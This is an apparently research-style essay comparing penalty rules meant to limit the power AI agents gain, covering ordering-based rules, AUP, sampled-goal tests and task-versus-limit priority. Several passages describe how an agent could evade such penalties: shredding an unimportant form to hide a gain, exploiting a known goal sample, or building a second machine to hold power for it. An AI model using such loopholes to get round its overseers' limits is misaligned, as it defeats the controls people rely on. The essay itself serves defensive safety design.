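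Designers often limit today's agents without measuring power. Two common techniques, according to *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), are keeping the trained policy close to a base policy and stopping training early. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) says that researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language-model agents when evaluating the agents, not when training them.

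### Three rules based on an ordering

Suppose the auxiliary list contains three goals. Compared with doing nothing, one action changes their attainable values by +4, +3 and +2, and another changes them by +6, +1 and −1. If we compare positions goal by goal, the first action leads to a better position than doing nothing does, while the second leads to one that can't be ranked against it.

We could penalize an agent only for gains that hold for every goal, penalize it for the largest gain for any goal, or forbid each action unless we can show that it produces no gain for any goal. These rules are proposals that none of the experiments above tested. The table compares them with AUP's average, omitting AUP's scaling.

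| Rule | Change of +4, +3, +2 | Change of +6, +1, −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute change | 3 | 2.67 |
| Agreed gain (the smallest change, or 0 if that is negative) | 2 | 0 |
| Largest gain | 4 | 6 |
| Strict rule | Forbidden | Forbidden |

If both actions earn the same task reward, an agent under the first two rules prefers the second action, but an agent penalized for its largest gain prefers the first.

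Whatever weights a prior gives the three goals, the average change lies between the smallest change, which is the agreed gain, and the largest. Limiting the weights narrows this range. If each goal must have a weight between 0.2 and 0.6, the average change runs from 2.6 to 3.4 for the first action and from 0.8 to 3.6 for the second. The second action therefore counts as a gain under every permitted prior, even though it is a loss for one goal.

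When we add a goal to the list, the agreed gain can only fall or stay the same, and the largest gain can only rise or stay the same. So as the list grows towards every possible goal, the agreement rule penalizes the agent less and the largest-gain rule penalizes it more. The strict rule has one advantage over the others. It uses only the signs of the changes, so doubling a goal's rewards can't turn a permitted action into a forbidden one. Under the other rules, every penalty in the table except the agreed gain of zero would change if we doubled the rewards of the right goal.

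### Hiding a gain by giving something up

The agreement rule has a serious loophole, because it gives an agent that gains a lot of power a reason to destroy something unimportant as well. Suppose an agent can take over a company's hiring, which would raise the attainable values of three goals by 60, 50 and 40. A fourth goal is to preserve one old application form. If the agent also shreds the form, that goal's value falls by 0.1 while the others rise, so the penalty drops to zero. AUP's penalty would still be about 37.5, because it averages the absolute changes and so counts losses as well as gains.

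If the list of goals is long enough, the agent doesn't need to destroy anything. Under discounting, very few pairs of states have the same order under every goal, so almost every action has an agreed gain of zero.

The penalty can be zero even when inclusion ranks the new position higher. If a caretaker adds an attic key to a bunch, anyone who wants only to open the front door gains nothing, so the smallest change across goals is 0. Using the average gain as the penalty whenever the change is negative for no goal and positive for at least one would fix this. But averaging requires weights on the goals again, and the agent can still avoid the penalty by shredding the form.

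A tolerance for small losses makes the loophole harder to use. For example, we could penalize the agent whenever its losses make up less than 5% of the total change across goals. The loss from shredding the form is under 0.1% of the change, so shredding it no longer avoids the penalty. To avoid the penalty on gains of 150, the agent would have to accept losses of about 7.9. The designer has to choose the tolerance, which is a goal-by-goal version of the violation ratio from almost stochastic dominance. The limits on the weights in the previous example work in a similar way.

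### A rule that forbids nearly everything

The strict rule forbids any action that makes the agent better at achieving any goal, so the agent can't get round it by giving something up in exchange. But this also rules out nearly every useful action, because nearly all of them make the agent better at something. Picking up a pen makes it easier to write, and walking towards a door makes it easier to leave.

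Suppose the outcomes available before and after an action are two random lists drawn from the same ten outcomes. The strict rule permits the action only if every outcome on the second list is also on the first, which has a probability of 5.6%. This exaggerates the problem, because real actions change fewer things. But in a gridworld with discounting, every step brings the agent closer to some cell and raises the attainable value of the goal of being there, so the rule forbids all movement.

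An agent allowed to take only actions that gain it no power will tend to do nothing. A heavy averaged penalty can have the same result, as it did for the SafeLife agent that stopped moving. In a different setting, *RLVP* (2026) reports that training on a penalty alone, with no reward for success, reduced task success to zero in every run.

A tolerance is again the obvious remedy, and here we can sometimes apply it without sampling goals or choosing weights. Turner and colleagues prove in the SafeLife paper that if an agent can certainly get from one state to another and back, in at most k steps each way, the attainable values of the two states differ by at most

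(1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ)

for every goal with rewards between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, the highest possible total is 100, and with k = 5 the difference is at most 4.9. So a designer who tolerates gains of up to 5 can permit an action whenever the agent could move within five steps, in either direction, between the resulting state and the one that doing nothing would lead to.

This lets the agent walk about and move crates, but small permitted gains can add up. If we compare each action only with inaction at that step, an agent can take a hundred steps that each pass the test. The same bound then allows a total change of up to 63 for some goal. AUP has less trouble with this because it penalizes each of the hundred steps. We could compare the agent with its starting position instead, but doing so led Krakovna and colleagues' agent to take the sushi.

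### What to do with unranked pairs

In the example with ten outcomes, inclusion leaves the positions before and after the action unranked 89% of the time. The agreement rule permits all these changes without penalty, and the strict rule forbids them. A designer may want a rule between these two.

Ranking pairs by inclusion where possible and by the average change otherwise gives the same results as using the average alone, because an average with positive weights already agrees with every ranking by inclusion. The designer can still use the partial ordering to see which rankings depend on the weights.

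The agent could refer those cases to a person. This might work for a few important decisions, but nobody could review 89% of an agent's actions. Orbit majority might reduce the number, since it ranks many more pairs by relabelling outcomes. Relabelling is a poor basis for a penalty, however, because it hides which abilities have changed. An agent that can no longer make tea but can now block its off-switch may rank the same as before. Krakovna and colleagues make a similar objection to penalising a fall in empowerment. If the agent replaced the sushi on the belt with a vase, empowerment might stay the same even though the vase broke.

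A more promising compromise is to penalize the average gain across goals and ignore losses, the reverse of relative reachability, which averages losses and ignores gains. The penalty is then 3 for the first action in the table and (6 + 1 + 0)/3, or 2.33, for the second. An agent can't lower it by giving up unrelated abilities. With any positive weights, the penalty is zero exactly when the action produces no gain for any goal on the list, so the ordering determines which actions go unpenalized, and the weights affect only how heavily a gain is penalized. This doesn't discourage breaking vases, which is a loss, but a designer could add a separate penalty for losses.

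One variant of AUP already penalises only gains in ability, but it measures them only for the agent's assigned goal. In the off-switch gridworld, an agent with this penalty accepted correction as long as λ was above 0.125. A critic replied that an agent's ability to pursue its own goal is a poor proxy for power. An agent with a narrow goal might gain many abilities that the goal doesn't need, so measuring gains across a longer list of goals seems safer.

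### Testing a pair with a sample of goals

A designer can check whether two positions are comparable by sampling K goals and calculating the value attainable for each goal from both positions. If the first position allows a higher value for one goal and the second allows a higher value for another, neither feasible set contains the other, so the two positions can't be ranked by inclusion. Two such goals are enough to prove this, regardless of how likely they are.

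The test needs only a few sampled goals in the running example, where the agent either rules out one of three candidates (removal) or makes one likelier (boost). If values are independent and uniformly distributed, a third of goals favour boost, so ten sampled goals include at least one that favours boost and one that favours removal about 98% of the time.

If none of K independently sampled goals favours the second position, this gives only a statistical limit on p, the share of all goals that do. The chance that all K samples miss those goals is (1 − p)^K. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% confidence upper limit on p of roughly 3/K.

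| Goals sampled without a disagreement | Upper limit on the disagreeing share |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If we sample 300 goals and none disagrees with the ranking of two positions, probably at most about 1% of goals disagree. That percentage still depends on the prior we sampled from. Suppose one position secures 999 outcomes and another secures only one other outcome. Under independent uniform values, the second is better for one goal in a thousand, and 300 samples miss every such goal 74% of the time. The test can show that few goals disagree, but not that the first position secures every outcome the second does. If the one outcome is blocking the off-switch, the test can easily miss the disagreement we most want to find.

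We can do better by choosing goals deliberately. In a deterministic world, we can settle inclusion by removing the reward for the current state and then testing one goal per state, each rewarding only that state.

Single-candidate goals aren't enough when chance is involved. Boost is better than removal for all three, but removal is better for goals that accept either of two candidates. Relative reachability has the same problem if we count only the three possible appointments. It gives no penalty for moving from removal to boost, although the agent can no longer guarantee keeping a candidate out.

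The statistical limit also assumes that we chose the two positions before drawing the goals. An agent that knows the sample can search for an action that helps only with goals outside it. Even without such a search, if 1,000 forbidden actions each help with 1% of goals, about 49 of them will pass a test with 300 goals. To be 95% confident about all 1,000 actions at once, we would need nearly 1,000 goals. Drawing new goals after the agent has proposed an action would avoid some of this problem.

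### The cost of many goals

A sample of 300 goals is large by the standards of these experiments. In the SafeLife study, each auxiliary goal needed its own network and a million steps of training. At that rate, 300 goals would take 300 million steps, 60 times as many as it took to train an agent without a penalty. Even with one goal, AUP raised the time per run from 6 GPU-hours to 8. Exact relative reachability requires computing how reachable every state is from every other, which Krakovna and colleagues consider impractical beyond gridworlds.

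A single network can cover many goals if it takes the goal as an input along with the state. In the future-task experiments, this approach handled a three-box puzzle on which the exact method ran out of memory, but it was less reliable. In the two-box puzzle, the agent averaged 0.53 side effects per episode, compared with none for the exact method and 2 for an agent without a penalty.

Such errors matter more for an ordering than for an average. Errors in different directions partly cancel when we average, but a single wrong sign can create a false disagreement in an ordering. Suppose one position is slightly better for every goal, but the network gets the sign wrong for 1% of goals, independently. If we test 300 goals, the chance of finding no disagreement is only 5%, so we will almost always classify the pair as incomparable. We can ignore differences smaller than the network's likely error,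 but we need to know how large that error is.

### The task first or the limit first?

*Multi-objective reinforcement learning* is another way to use an ordering. It gives the agent several rewards instead of one, and many of its methods look for policies that no other policy *Pareto dominates*, meaning that no other policy is at least as good on every reward and better on at least one. This resembles the goal-by-goal comparison of positions, but it compares what a single policy achieves for all rewards together, while power depends on the best policy for each goal separately. An agent that can appoint either Ann or Ben attains 1 for each of the two goals, although no policy appoints both.

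We can still treat the task as one objective and the limit on power as another. Saisubramanian and colleagues put the task first and reduce side effects only within a *slack*, the amount of task performance the designer is willing to lose. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) contrasts this with its own method, which puts the constraint on harm first and lets the agent pursue its objective within that constraint.

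Whether the task or the limit on power comes first can change what the agent does. Suppose the action with changes of +4, +3 and +2 earns 9 points for the task, the action with +6, +1 and −1 earns 10, and doing nothing earns 0. If the task comes first with a slack of 1, both actions are acceptable, and the agent picks the first because its largest gain is smaller. With no slack, it picks the second, and would even if that action's largest gain were 600. If the limit comes first, the agent picks the first action when no gain may exceed 5, and does nothing when no gain may exceed 3. Putting the limit first suits a designer who would accept an idle agent to avoid a powerful one. With either order, the designer still has to decide how much gain is too much.

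### Power held by something else

All these rules measure what the agent itself could do. Critics of AUP point out that an agent may be able to build a second machine that pursues the task with great power and also restricts the agent, which keeps the agent's own attainable values low. Once the machine exists, even the strict rule may not forbid anything, because no goal on the list becomes easier for the agent to achieve. Adding goals or choosing a better ordering doesn't help, because the rules would still compare only the agent's own feasible sets.

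The agent might reveal its plan while building the machine, if it could still use the half-finished parts for other goals. But defenders and critics of AUP haven't settled whether a sufficiently capable agent could time the work to avoid this. A designer could also measure what other people are able to do, as Heitzig and Potham's index does, and penalise the agent for any loss. The second machine would then count against the agent if it took options away from other people, whoever controlled the machine.
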